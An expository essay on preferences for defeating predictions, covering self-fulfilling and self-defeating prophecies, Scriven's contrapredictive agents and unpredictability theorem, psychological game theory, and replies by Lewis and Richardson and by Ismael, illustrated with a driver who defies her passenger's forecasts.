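# Preferences for defeating predictions: anti-inductive and self-defeating preferences in decision theory and agent design

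## Induction, prediction and preferences against being predicted

A driver is approaching a fork in the road when her passenger says, "You will turn left." Both roads lead home, and until that moment she did not care which one she took. Now she wants to turn right, only because he said left. If he had said right, she would want to turn left.

Her wish is an anti-inductive preference, one that favors an action or event because it departs from a pattern someone has predicted. The prediction could come from a passenger, a machine with a record of her last hundred trips, a general expectation about what most drivers will do, or the driver herself, who may know her habits well enough to predict the turn before she decides on it. The preference can also concern events the person does not control, as when a reader of detective stories hopes the murderer will be someone she did not suspect.

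Such preferences raise a difficulty for decision theory, the study of what an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. A forecast usually informs a choice, as when someone hears that it will rain and takes an umbrella. But the passenger's forecast is about the choice itself, and hearing it changes which choice is best.

### The terms

Induction is inferring what will happen from what has happened. A passenger who has seen a driver turn left on forty evenings expects him to turn left on the forty-first, and becomes more confident as the pattern continues. Physicists arrived at Newton's laws in much the same way.

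A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes the agent prefers. The driver's function might give 1 to any turn that differs from the passenger's prediction and 0 to any turn that matches it. "Turning right" has no number by itself, because the description of the outcome has to include the prediction.

Expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) gives an example using benefits. An act with a nine in ten chance of bringing a benefit B, and a one in ten chance of losing the agent twice as much, has an expected benefit of 0.9B − 0.2B, or 0.7B. If the passenger keeps his forecast to himself and the driver thinks it 80 per cent likely that he expects her to turn left, then turning right has an expected utility of 0.8 for her and turning left has 0.2.

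A mixed strategy is a random choice with stated probabilities. If the driver tosses a fair coin and turns right on heads, the passenger can know this strategy and still be wrong about the turn half the time.

A reaction function is the rule that gives the actual outcome, or its probability, for each possible prediction. The driver's rule turns "left" into right and "right" into left. A fixed point is a prediction that the reaction function returns unchanged, so it is correct once made. The driver's rule has no fixed point if the passenger must name one road, but it can have one if he may announce a percentage. If he tells her she is 50 per cent likely to turn left, neither turn would count as defying him, and if she then tosses her coin, his forecast is accurate.

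### Belief, environment and preference

Besides preferences, people have called certain beliefs anti-inductive, and certain environments.

Someone with an anti-inductive belief thinks that the more often a pattern has occurred, the less likely it is to continue. For example, a motorist who has sped past the same police station three times without a fine might feel surer each time that the next trip will bring one. *Anti-induction and Self-Reinforcement*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives a starker example. An agent has to guess at each step whether a screen will flash A or B, and the screen always flashes A. The agent guesses B, sees that it was wrong, and becomes more confident that B is next because A has now appeared once more. Whatever the agent's starting opinion, a long enough run of As will lead it to expect B.

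The agent can also apply anti-induction to the rule's own record. If the rule had predicted well so far, the agent would have a reason to expect it to predict badly from now on. In front of this screen it has predicted badly every time, so by the same rule the agent has a reason to trust it. The agent can avoid this circularity by applying the rule to everything except itself. *Anti-induction and Self-Reinforcement* treats this exemption as a valid way to update, although it looks suspicious.

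In an anti-inductive environment, a regularity stops being useful once agents learn of it and act on it. Yudkowsky (2009) applied the word to financial markets in *Markets are Anti-Inductive*, since traders who spot a profitable pattern bid the profit away. One reply to the post extended the idea to every contest against opponents that learn, and gave antibiotic resistance as an example. When doctors exploit a weakness in a bacterium, they make that weakness rarer. How far induction helps in such a contest depends on which side adapts faster. Another reply pointed out that many regularities persist after people learn of them. A biased coin stays biased when gamblers learn of the bias, and two shares in the same company keep trading at nearly the same price however many people notice, because no one profits from breaking the pattern.

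An anti-inductive preference concerns what an agent wants. It neither implies nor follows from anti-inductive beliefs or an anti-inductive environment. In an expected utility calculation, the probabilities come from the agent's beliefs and the utilities from its preferences, while the environment determines what actually happens. Any of these can change without changing the others.

The agent at the screen has the belief and nothing else. It would be glad to guess right, and the screen goes on showing A whatever anyone knows about it. The bacteria make for an anti-inductive environment in which nobody need have an anti-inductive belief or preference: the doctors can reason inductively about resistance and want their drugs to keep working, and bacteria do not believe or want anything. To find the preference by itself, suppose that the driver's workplace lies down the left-hand road. She would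 still enjoy proving her passenger wrong, but not enough to miss a day's pay. Every morning he says left, and every morning she turns left, wishing mildly that she could do otherwise. His forecasts go on succeeding, and she expects by ordinary induction that he will make the same one tomorrow. (If her wish outweighed every other difference between the roads, she would be what the philosopher Michael Scriven called a contrapredictive agent.)

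A preference for defeating predictions can still produce an anti-inductive environment. A driver who is free to act on this preference is such an environment for her passenger, because she will drop any habit that he discovers and announces. She may also need to be good at induction herself. To defy a forecast she has not heard, she must guess it, and her best evidence is his past predictions.

"Anti-inductive preference" is not a settled term. Yudkowsky remarked that "anti-inductive" was not standard terminology even for markets, and another forum post, *What if human reasoning is anti-inductive?*, uses the word for a style of reasoning suited to people who see patterns too readily. Most of the relevant work uses other terms. Philosophers of free will have written about agents who try to falsify predictions, sociologists about self-defeating prophecies, economists about crowds in which everyone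 wants to be in the minority, and decision theorists about choices that look worse once the agent expects to make them.

### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

A prediction can also help to bring about what it predicts. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, coined the phrase for a belief that is initially false but leads people to act in ways that make it true. He illustrates it with a fictional bank in 1932, the Last National Bank, which is solvent and holds much of its money in liquid assets. On a Wednesday a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to take out their savings, the queues alarm other depositors, and by the end of Thursday the bank, which would have lasted for years without the rumour, has failed.

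Merton concluded that public predictions become part of the situation they describe. He thought this happened only in human affairs, since predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". He also believed for a time that this effect separated the social sciences from the natural sciences, but later abandoned that view, arguing that in biology, too, expectations often help bring about what is expected.

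Merton describes the opposite effect only in a footnote to the 1948 article. A "suicidal prophecy" changes people's behaviour so much from what it would otherwise have been that the prophecy fails. He refers the reader to his 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, for a general statement. Such a prophecy is now usually called a self-defeating prophecy. In the biblical story of Jonah, for example, Jonah announces that Nineveh will be destroyed, the inhabitants mend their ways, and God spares the city. Jonah had at first run away because he was afraid this would happen.

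The reaction functions for these cases are as follows. The entry for a reassured Nineveh is based on the assumption that, without a warning, its people would have carried on as before.

| Case | One prediction and its result | The opposite prediction and its result | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halley's comet | "It will return": it returns | "It will not return": it returns | One |
| The Last National Bank | "It will fail": it fails | "It will stand": it stands | Two |
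| Nineveh | "It will fall": it stands | "It will stand": it falls | None |
| The driver at the fork | "Left": she turns right | "Right": she turns left | None |

The people of Nineveh and the driver react to predictions in the same way, but only the driver has an anti-inductive preference. The Ninevites wanted to live, and would have hoped Jonah was right if he had foretold a long and prosperous future. The driver does not care which road she takes and objects only to the passenger having predicted it. Reversing the prediction distinguishes the two motives, because the Ninevites would still want to live, while the driver would now want the other road. A prophecy can therefore defeat itself without anyone wanting to defeat a prediction, as long as the hearers dislike the outcome and can prevent it.

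Later sociologists have tightened the definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, requires three steps: someone believes that a thing has a certain property, acts on the belief, and by acting gives the thing that property. For example, a teacher believes that a pupil is gifted and so teaches her better, and the pupil does well as a result. This counts as a self-fulfilling prophecy only if the pupil would have done poorly had the teacher thought her mediocre. If she would have done well regardless, the teacher's belief was merely accurate.

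Biggs also replaces "false" with "false or arbitrary", because sometimes there is no prior fact for the belief to get wrong. When police attack an unruly crowd and it fights back, it is hard to say whether the crowd was peaceable beforehand, but we can still say it would have dispersed if the police had held off. He explicitly requires, as Merton did only implicitly, that at least some of those involved misunderstand what happened and think the belief was true all along. British motorists keep to the left because they expect one another to, but they all know this, so their expectation is not a self-fulfilling prophecy on his definition.

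The condition about misunderstanding suits the social problems that interest Biggs, but it fits the driver and her passenger poorly, because both can see what effect the forecast has. For predictions about choices, the looser sense is more useful, in which a self-fulfilling prophecy helps to make itself true and a self-defeating prophecy helps to make itself false. Biggs sets self-defeating prophecies aside for lack of space, though he comments that they have attracted little attention and may matter a good deal. He suggests the pursuit of positional goods as an example, meaning goods whose worth to one person depends on others having less of them. If everybody believes that a diploma will put its holder ahead, and everybody gets one, it puts nobody ahead.

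### Parfit's self-defeating theories

In moral philosophy, "self-defeating" also describes theories. Parfit applies it to theories that give people aims, such as the Self-interest Theory, which says that each person's supremely rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible for him. He calls a theory "indirectly individually self-defeating" when a person who tries to achieve the aims it gives him achieves them less well on the whole. In the summary given in Adams's *Should Ethics Be Impersonal* (1989), the defeat is direct if it comes from doing what the theory recommends, and indirect if it comes from trying to do it or being disposed to do it. It is individual if one person's adherence frustrates that person's aims, and collective if everyone's adherence frustrates everyone's aims. Overfishing is a collective case because each fisherman may do better by trying to catch more, but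 all of them do worse if they all try.

An example of the indirect, individual kind is a man whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He offers the only other driver for miles a large reward, payable on arrival, for a lift home. But he never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and he cannot lie convincingly. The driver can see that the man would gain nothing by paying once he was home, so she drives off. The man is stranded overnight because he always acts in his own interest, and he would have done better as someone who keeps promises even at a loss.

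Parfit denies that such cases refute the Self-interest Theory. Under the theory, the man should make his life go well, which does not require him to be someone who never acts against his own interests. If he can acquire a disposition that would serve his interests better, he should acquire it.

None of this requires anyone to want a prediction to fail. Conversely, an anti-inductive preference need not be self-defeating in Parfit's sense. When the driver hears the prediction "left" and turns right, she tries to make the prediction fail and succeeds.

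A preference can be called self-defeating in a further sense when the forecast is the agent's own. Suppose the driver is alone and wants to do something other than what she expects of herself. If she concludes that she will turn right, she has a reason to turn left. If she then concludes that she will turn left, she has a reason to turn right. If she always forecasts herself correctly, her wish will go unsatisfied whether or not she tries to satisfy it, so trying is not the cause of her failure. Her problem is that each conclusion about what she will do removes her reason for doing it. The man in the desert, by contrast, wants to get home throughout, and nothing he discovers about his own future conduct gives him a reason to want anything else.

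## Utility functions that reward the unpredicted action

The utility function given earlier for the driver at the fork assigns 1 to a turn her passenger did not predict and 0 to one he did, so it ignores any difference between the roads. If one road is quicker than the other, whether she defies his prediction depends on how much she values saving time compared with proving him wrong.

### Scriven's threshold

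In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965), Michael Scriven calls a person contrapredictive if he cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about anything he could gain by choosing on the merits. Scriven imagines smirking at a man who is deciding whether to marry and telling him that his decision is already obvious. The man may take no notice, or he may care most about proving Scriven wrong. Scriven thought the second case was common in cards, business, love and war.

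Let ū_i stand for the utility of option i when the predictor has predicted it, and u for the utility of picking an option he has not predicted. The agent is contrapredictive if

u > max ū_i − min ū_i

or in words, if u exceeds the gap between the best and the worst option when predicted. A footnote makes clear that u is a bonus on top of whatever the option is worth by itself. For cases where the bonus varies between options, Scriven requires the lowest total of value and bonus to be higher than the highest value without a bonus. The worst option, taken against a prediction, must beat the best option taken in line with one.

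Suppose the left road is worth 5 to the driver and the right road 3, so the gap is 2. The table gives the value of each turn for a bonus of 3 and a bonus of 1.

| Bonus | Passenger says | Value of turning left | Value of turning right | She turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | "Left" | 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 | Right |
| 3 | "Right" | 5 + 3 = 8 | 3 | Left |
| 1 | "Left" | 5 | 3 + 1 = 4 | Left |
| 1 | "Right" | 5 + 1 = 6 | 3 | Left |

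With a bonus of 3, she takes whichever road he didn't predict. With a bonus of 1, she still turns left after he says she will, as she did on the mornings when she had to get to work. With a bonus of exactly 2, the two roads are equally good for her if he predicts left.

With three or more options, Scriven's condition is stricter than an agent needs in order to falsify every prediction. If a third road worth 1 is added, the gap between best and worst becomes 4, so a bonus of 3 no longer makes the driver contrapredictive. She would still defy any single prediction, because the bonus is larger than the gap between her best and second-best options. Told "left", she would take the right road for 6, and told anything else, she would take the left road for 8. A driver who met Scriven's condition would also defy the passenger if the only other road open to her were the worst one. Scriven used the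 condition to argue that nobody can rationally forecast such an agent if the agent knows everything the forecast is based on.

She can be sure of the bonus only if she knows the prediction. Scriven suggests that an agent that cannot find out should choose at random among its n options, which leaves the predictor a 1/n chance of being right. An agent that can work out the prediction and act against it gains u/n more on average, where u is the bonus. With a bonus of 3, and ignoring any difference between the roads, the gain is 1.5 with two roads and 0.3 with ten.

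### Forecasts given as probabilities

If the passenger announces a percentage instead of a road, the bonus has to depend on the figure he gives. Scriven mentions in passing a weaker notion of contrapredictivity that uses probabilities, but does not develop it. A simple version is

U(i) = v_i + k(1 − q_i)

where v_i is the value of option i by itself, q_i is the probability the forecaster gives it, and k is the largest bonus available. An option that he thought impossible earns the whole of k, and one he was certain of earns nothing.

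With two options, q_2 is 1 − q_1. The first option is then worth v_1 + k(1 − q_1), and the second is worth v_2 + kq_1. These are equal when

q_1 = 1/2 + (v_1 − v_2)/(2k)

The agent prefers the second option if the forecast for the first is above this figure, and the first option if it is below. The only accurate forecast is therefore the figure itself. For values of 5 and 3 and k = 3, this figure is 1/2 + 2/6, or 5/6. At that forecast, turning left is worth 5 + 3 × 1/6 = 5.5 to the driver, and turning right is worth 3 + 3 × 5/6 = 5.5.

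If k is 2, the formula gives a probability of 1. If k is smaller, it gives a number above 1, which means left is the better road whatever the forecast, and "certainly left" is correct. Mixing therefore begins when k passes v_1 − v_2, which is Scriven's threshold for two options. As k rises further, the self-consistent forecast moves towards an even chance. It is 90 per cent for k = 2.5, 75 per cent for k = 4 and 60 per cent for k = 10. If the two roads are equally good, it is 50 per cent for any positive k.

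With three roads, the threshold for mixing no longer matches Scriven's. If the roads have values of 5, 3 and 1, mixing still begins at k = 2, the gap between the best two roads, but Scriven's threshold is 4. The mixture includes the worst road only when k is above 6, because below that the road is worse than the other two even with the full bonus for an unexpected turn.

A forecast that the driver will turn left with probability 5/6 leaves her indifferent between left and right, so her utility function gives her no reason to turn left exactly five times in six. She could do so by rolling a die and turning right on a six, and the forecast is accurate only if she uses this or an equivalent method. The calculation also assumes that the forecast stays fixed while she chooses. If the forecast changed with her own probabilities, a different mixture would give her higher expected utility.

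The same formula describes a passenger who always names one road but varies which. If he says "left" with probability q_1, her average bonus for turning left is k(1 − q_1). She is again indifferent at 5/6, but this is now the probability that he says "left", not the probability that she turns left. If he only wants to be right as often as possible, he will be willing to vary his answer only if she is equally likely to take either road. In equilibrium, he says "left" five times in six and she turns left half the time.

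Scriven expected a contrapredictive agent's stable strategy to be a mixture slightly biased towards the better options, and compared it to bluffing in poker. He thought the size of the bias would depend on the predictor's "sensitivity", but gave no formula. The two cases above suggest that the size depends a good deal on the kind of predictor. When the predictor gives an accurate percentage forecast, the bias is large at k = 3 and becomes slight only when k is many times the gap between the roads. There is no bias when the predictor is a passenger who names roads and counts his successes.

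A self-consistent forecast exists in the formula because the bonus shrinks gradually as the forecast rises. If the bonus disappears all at once, there may be no such forecast. In *Language-based Games* (2013), Bob wants to propose to Alice, but only if it will be a complete surprise. If Alice's beliefs about him are accurate, she suspects a proposal whenever he proposes with any probability above zero, and he then prefers not to propose. If he never proposes, she suspects nothing, and he would like to propose. Unlike the driver with k = 3, who is indifferent at one forecast, Bob always prefers one action to the other. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own, even when Bob may randomise.

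### Beliefs inside the utility function

In an ordinary game, a player's utility depends only on how the game goes, but in the formula above it also depends on what the passenger expected. Suppose k = 3 and the driver turns left. The turn is worth 6.5 to the driver if the passenger gave it a probability of 1/2, and 5.5 if he gave it 5/6. Her road and arrival time are the same in both cases, so the passenger's belief has changed the utility itself, not just a probability that weights it.

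One solution is to include the prediction in the outcomes, as the driver's 1-and-0 function already did. "Turning left" becomes two outcomes: turning left after he said "left", worth 5, and turning left after he said "right", worth 8. Turning right also splits into two outcomes, worth 3 and 6. These four numbers form an ordinary utility function. A prediction stated as a percentage can be included in the same way.

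Economists have long used this device for people who care about how they get a result as well as what it is. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) cites Amartya Sen's objection that the resulting preference may be "a devised construction" that does not plausibly describe what the person wants. For example, a man who refuses to earn money illegally may be obeying a rule, and it would be odd to say that he desires whatever outcome the rule leaves him with. The paper adds that the modeller has to rank the enlarged outcomes again for every problem. Both objections are weak against the driver's utility function, because she does want the unpredicted turn, and the rule "the value of the road, plus a bonus if he did not predict it" covers any number of roads.

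A more serious difficulty arises when the prediction is only something the other person believes, rather than a remark or a note in a sealed envelope. The standard model for players who are uncertain about one another is the Bayesian game, in which each player has a "type" that captures what she knows and believes about the state of the world, and a strategy that assigns an action to each type. *Bayesian Games with Intentions* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2020) illustrates what this model can handle with a student whose teacher asks him a yes-or-no question. He has no idea of the answer. A right answer is worth 5 to him, passing is worth −2, and a wrong answer is worth −5, or −15 if a classmate knows the right one. Guessing is worth 0 on average if the classmate is ignorant and −5 if she knows, so he should guess in the first case and pass in the second. His choice depends on what he thinks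 she believes, and the model handles this easily because her belief is about the answer.

The model cannot represent a player who wants to surprise her opponent with her action, because the states do not include actions and so his type cannot include a belief about what she will do. Adding actions to the states would tie each type to an action, while the usual definition of equilibrium relies on being able to try any action for any type. Bjorndahl and colleagues therefore give each player both an intended action, which her type fixes and others can have beliefs about, and an actual one. A player who wants to surprise her opponent gets 1 if he gave zero probability to her intending the action she actually takes, and 0 otherwise. An opponent who gives every action some positive probability can never be surprised in this sense. In equilibrium the intended and actual actions must be the same,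 and some games of this kind have no equilibrium.

The other main treatment is psychological game theory, which puts beliefs into the utility function. *Psychological games and sequential rationality* (Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1989) introduced the theory, letting a player's utility depend on her own beliefs at the start of the game, including her beliefs about what others believe. The driver's bonus could then depend on her belief, when they set out, about what her passenger expected. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) extended the theory to other players' beliefs and to beliefs that change during play. The bonus can then depend on what the passenger actually expects at the fork, even if the driver doesn't know it, and she maximises her average utility over her guesses about his expectation.

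Economists have mostly studied guilt, kindness and reputation in this way. The survey *Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2019) opens with an experiment on lying. A subject rolls a die in private and is paid the number he reports, except that a six pays nothing. In the model the survey presents, his utility is his payment minus θ times the amount by which an observer expects him to have overstated his roll, with a six counted as zero. If θ is above 2, the observer cannot correctly expect either complete honesty or complete selfishness. An observer who expected honesty would not suspect a report of five, so the subject would always report five. An observer who expected everybody to report five would infer an average overstatement of 2.5, and the subject would do better to report a six.

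The model predicts partial lying instead. In the experiment, 35 per cent of subjects reported a five and 25 per cent a four, where honest reports would have given about 17 per cent each. Partial lying should disappear when the observer can also see the roll, and later experimenters who showed the observer the roll found a change in that direction. This is reasonable evidence that people's payoffs depend on what others believe, but not that people like to defeat predictions. Subjects want to seem honest, and would be content for the observer to predict correctly that they will be honest.

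*Gift giving with emotions* (Ruffle, 1999) models surprise more directly, by having the giver and receiver compare the gift with what they had expected. Depending on their beliefs and the cost of the gift, giving may be an equilibrium, not giving may be an equilibrium, or the only equilibrium may be one in which the giver randomises.

### Wanting to match and wanting to differ

If k in the formula is negative, the agent wants to do what the passenger predicts. With values of 5 and 3 and k = −3, the left road is worth 5 and the right road 0 when the passenger predicts "left", while the left road is worth 2 and the right road 3 when he predicts "right". The agent therefore takes whichever road the passenger predicts.

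Higher-order decision theory expresses such wishes without attaching numbers to them. Hedges and colleagues start from a "context", a function that gives the outcome of each move the agent could make, and define a goal as a rule that picks out the good moves in any context. Maximising utility is one such rule. Another belongs to a judge in a contest between A and B, decided by majority vote, who does not care who wins but wants to have voted for the winner. His context turns his vote into the name of the winner. A good vote is one that the context returns unchanged, so his goal is to find a fixed point. (The function here runs from his vote to the result, and not, like a reaction function, from a prediction to the act.)

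Suppose he is one of three judges. If the other two split their votes, whoever he votes for wins, so both of his possible votes are fixed points. If they both vote for A, then A wins whatever he does, so only a vote for A is a fixed point. If a context has no fixed point, the usual convention is to treat him as equally satisfied with every move.

*Higher-Order Decision Theory* mentions a wish to differ as another goal of this kind, but all its worked examples involve wishes to match. A wish to differ appears in the companion paper, *Higher-Order Game Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015), in the game of matching pennies. Each of two players secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. The first player's goal is a fixed point, while the second player's, which the paper labels "non-fix", is any move that differs from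 the first player's. If the first player's coin represents a guess about the second player's, the second player's goal is the driver's wish to prove her passenger wrong.

In the contest, a judge with the same goal wants to have voted for the loser. If the other two judges both vote for A, she succeeds by voting for B. If they split, her vote decides the result, so whichever side she votes for wins.

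These goals sort moves only into good and bad, so "non-fix" alone cannot express the difference between a bonus of 1 and a bonus of 3. It can, however, be combined with other goals in order of priority, as the companion paper does for a couple whose first priority is to spend the evening together and whose second is to go where each prefers. An agent whose first priority is to defy the prediction, and whose second is to take the best remaining road, behaves like Scriven's contrapredictive agent. With the priorities reversed, she would defy her passenger only when two or more roads tied for best.

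### What the agent wants to depart from

So far, the prediction has mostly been another person's forecast of the agent's act. The same bonus can also apply to the agent's own forecast of its act. Psychological game theory allows this, since Battigalli and Dufwenberg count a player's plan among her beliefs. The bonus can also apply to the agent's forecast of what it will observe, which it may be unable to influence. This second case fits the definition of a psychological game in *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024), where a player's utility can depend on both the actions taken and her own belief about the outcome.

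If an agent wants to differ from the majority, her utility function doesn't need to include beliefs, because what the others do is already part of the outcome. Forecasts matter to her only because she has to choose before she knows what the others have chosen.

| Target | Example | Utility | What the agent can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another's forecast of my act | The driver turns right because her passenger expects left | v_i + k(1 − q_i), where q_i is his probability that she takes road i | Act against the forecast, if she knows it or can work it out |
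| My own forecast of my act | The driver, alone, wants to do something other than what she expects of herself | v_i + k(1 − p_i), where p_i is her own probability that she takes road i | Choose differently, though deciding to do so also changes the forecast |
| My forecast of what I will observe | A reader hopes the murderer is someone she did not suspect | v_e + k(1 − r_e), where r_e is her probability for event e | Often nothing once the book is open, though she can choose which book to read |
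| The majority's act | A driver wants the road that most others avoid | v_i, plus k if most of the others take a different road | Guess what the others will do, when they may be guessing too |

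## Whether a predictor can forecast an agent that wants to defy it

If the passenger says "left" aloud, the driver can defeat the prediction by turning right. If he instead writes his forecast on a slip of paper and keeps it in his pocket, she has nothing to react to. Scriven argued that even then, under certain conditions, the passenger could not predict her turn by studying her habits, however much he knew about her.

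### Scriven's theorem

The theorem concerns a predictor who tries to infer someone's choice from a body of information. This includes any laws and generalisations he relies on as well as particular facts. Scriven makes three assumptions about the person choosing:

1. She chooses rationally between two or more options, and could take any of them if she decided to.
2. She is contrapredictive towards this predictor, meaning that she gains more by defying him than she could lose by taking a worse option.
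3. She knows what information he has, and can work out everything it implies about her choice before she has to make it.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the passenger's information implies that the driver will turn left, and suppose she does turn left. He is rational and accepts his information, so he forecasts "left". She has the same information and enough time to process it, so she knows what he has forecast. She is contrapredictive, so she turns right, which contradicts the supposition that she turns left. Scriven concludes that the passenger's information either implies a false forecast, in which case some of the information is false, or implies no forecast.

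This goes further than the familiar point that announcing a forecast can spoil it, which a forecaster can avoid by keeping quiet. Under Scriven's conditions, silence doesn't help, because a passenger whose information is entirely true has no forecast to keep secret.

Scriven also thought the driver was harder to predict than a fair coin, because the coin's odds are known. Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) similarly distinguishes a radioactive atom, which decays with known probabilities, from a system to which nobody can reliably assign probabilities. On Scriven's view, the driver is like the second. If the passenger had good evidence that she favours the quicker road, she could discover this and stop favouring it. Once he has no grounds for any forecast, she may well take the quicker road, but he could not have justifiably predicted that.

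The agent could choose at random without copying the predictor's reasoning. It would lose u/n on average, where u is its bonus for surprising the predictor and n is the number of options, so the loss shrinks as the number of options grows.

An agent can therefore gain by adding options, even poor ones. Scriven's example is a nuclear attacker choosing between two cities. A defender who concentrates all his missiles around one city has a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack there. If the attacker picks at random, the defender's overall chance is 37.5 per cent. If the attacker adds three more cities, it falls to 15 per cent. The new targets may be worth less to the attacker, but Scriven thought the gain from surprise would usually outweigh the loss.

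Scriven offered an experiment in reply to the objection that a person whose choice was really predictable could not act against a correct forecast. A predictor guesses whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven does the opposite. Each guess has only a one in two chance of differing from the forecast that someone who knew everything would make. After ten trials, the chance that the predictor has never matched that forecast is 1 in 1,024, and Scriven has defied every guess.

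The experiment proves less than Scriven supposed. Someone who knew everything would know which guess the predictor was about to announce, and would expect Scriven to do the opposite. The announced guess therefore differed from the omniscient forecast on every trial, and more trials would not change this. The experiment does show that a person can respond to "left" by turning right and to "right" by turning left, which Scriven called a fairly trivial feat.

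### Forecasts the theorem allows

The theorem rules out well-founded forecasts of a specific choice when the agent shares the predictor's information. The passenger may still guess correctly. If he does so often enough to have reason to trust his guesses, Scriven would say he has discovered a new fact, that he is a good instrument for predicting this driver. That fact is then part of his information. If the driver learns it and can also find out what he currently guesses, she can do something else.

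The same reasoning applies to a predictive gadget whose workings are unknown. During a trial period, nobody has reason to trust its readings, so the theorem does not apply and the gadget may be right every time. By the end of the trial, its record justifies trusting it. If the agent knows the record and can see the readings, the gadget must fail from then on.

The passenger can also succeed by knowing something the driver doesn't know he knows. Suppose she thinks he has only the record of her past trips, which suggests she will turn left, so she plans to turn right. If he has overheard her telling a friend this plan, he can correctly forecast "right". This may not work for long, because repeated successes will suggest to her that he has another source. Scriven advised a predictor with secret information to save it for when the stakes were high. Scriven also warned that the agent can err by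 overestimating the predictor. If the passenger had never seen the record and expected "right" for some weak reason, the driver would make him correct by turning right to outwit him.

Vaguer forecasts are safe too. If the passenger predicts one road out of ten, a friend in the back seat who knows this can confidently forecast that the driver won't take it, though that leaves nine possible roads. With only two roads, the friend's forecast is as specific as the passenger's, and it is correct. The driver could want to defy the friend as well, but if one of them expects "left" and the other "right", one of them will be right whichever road she takes. In general, an agent with n options can be sure of defying at most n − 1 predictors at once.

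Scriven denied that the predictor could avoid defeat by forecasting percentages instead of particular turns. If the passenger concludes that the driver will turn left r per cent of the time, the driver can turn left (100 − r) per cent of the time instead. This rule fails at r = 50, where the two percentages are equal, but she could still falsify that forecast by always turning left. She would have a reason to do so only if she wants to defeat percentage forecasts, and not just predictions of a particular turn.

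A third party with better information can often forecast the agent, so critics might say that the theorem doesn't establish unpredictability. Scriven replied by comparing it to Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statement neither provable nor refutable. Stronger axioms may settle that statement, but they leave others open. Similarly, he thought, each increase in a predictor's knowledge makes some forecasts possible and makes others impossible once the agent knows as much.

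### Lewis and Richardson's reply

Lewis and Richardson raised a stronger objection in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). They argued that Scriven's proof depends on an unstated premise that both parties, whom they called the predictor and the avoider, can have enough time to finish their calculations. The predictor has to calculate what the avoider will do, and she has to reproduce his calculation to defy him, so the time each needs depends on how much calculating the other does.

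Two computers show what is wrong with this. One has to forecast whether the other will output "left" or "right", and the other has to work out the forecast and output the opposite. Each does its job by simulating the other, and simulating a calculation takes at least one step more than the calculation itself. If the predictor runs for p steps and the avoider for a steps, both can finish only if

p ≥ a + 1 and a ≥ p + 1

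No pair of numbers satisfies both. Adding the two conditions gives p + a ≥ p + a + 2.

Without deadlines, each machine would simulate the other simulating it, and neither would ever output anything. Each therefore needs a deadline and a default output for when it runs out of time. Suppose the default is "left" for both. If the avoider has 1,000 steps and the predictor has 2,000, the predictor can simulate the avoider's whole run and correctly forecast that it will run out of time and output "left". If the avoider has 5,000 steps instead, the predictor runs out of time at 2,000 and forecasts "left", while the avoider has enough steps to simulate this and output "right". Raising the predictor's limit to 10,000 steps makes its forecast correct again.

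Lewis and Richardson held that every failure of prediction in such a contest comes from a limit on the predictor's calculation, and that someone could in principle always raise that limit. If predictor and avoider could both finish their calculations with complete data, the forecast would be both true and false. They concluded that Scriven's argument refutes its own hidden premise that both can finish.

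The theorem still holds as a conditional statement, because its third condition explicitly includes the agent's ability to finish. But Scriven's claim about the limiting case, in which the predictor has all possible information and the agent shares it, fails. If the driver's behaviour is deterministic, complete information about her implies which way she will turn, so by Scriven's own proof she cannot have worked out everything it implies. The theorem is safer when the information is modest, as in the poker games and military decisions Scriven had in mind. A player who knows that his opponent has seen him bluff three times can work out what this suggests without simulating anyone's brain.

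*Uncomputability and free will* (Nayakar and Srikanth, 2012) gives a version without deadlines. Suppose a program A could take any other program and any input, and always report correctly, in finite time, whether the result will be 0 or 1. Someone could then write a program R that takes a program's code, uses A to find out what that program outputs when given its own code, and outputs the opposite. When R is given its own code, it outputs the opposite of whatever A reports that R will output, so no such A can exist. A program that is right whenever it answers must run forever on this case.

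Nayakar and Srikanth also suggest that free will is an uncomputable process outside physics. Their proof gives little support to this, because R is an ordinary program that would be easy to write if A existed.

### A box that lights the wrong lamp

Computing faster doesn't help a predictor that has to reveal its forecast. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that lights a green lamp when someone enters the prediction "red" and a red lamp when someone enters "green". Anyone could build this box from a few switches, and it defeats the prediction without simulating the predictor.

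The box seems to conflict with determinism, the thesis that the laws of nature and the state of the universe at one time fix its state at every later time. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole future because it knew all the laws and the position of every particle. Those laws and positions supposedly determine which lamp will light, yet the intellect would be wrong if it had to enter its prediction into the box.

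Ismael replies that determinism does not imply that such an intellect could exist inside the universe. In Newton's physics, any list of past events is compatible with more than one future, because the list might leave out a force. A predictor would have to know that its list was complete, and it can never establish this by observing one event after another. In special relativity, an event that could not have affected the prediction can still affect the outcome. If a lamp lights one second after the prediction, an influence travelling at the speed of light can reach it during that second from an event 300,000 kilometres away.

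These gaps in the predictor's knowledge do not fully explain its failure. Engineers also know nothing about distant events that might interfere with an ordinary lamp, yet they forecast its behaviour with near certainty, whereas the predictor fails with the box every time. A better explanation is the second half of Ismael's account, that every route from the predictor's data to the lamp runs through the prediction itself. To find out which lamp will light, the predictor must therefore first find out what it will predict. An onlooker who sees "red" go in does not have this problem and can forecast green.

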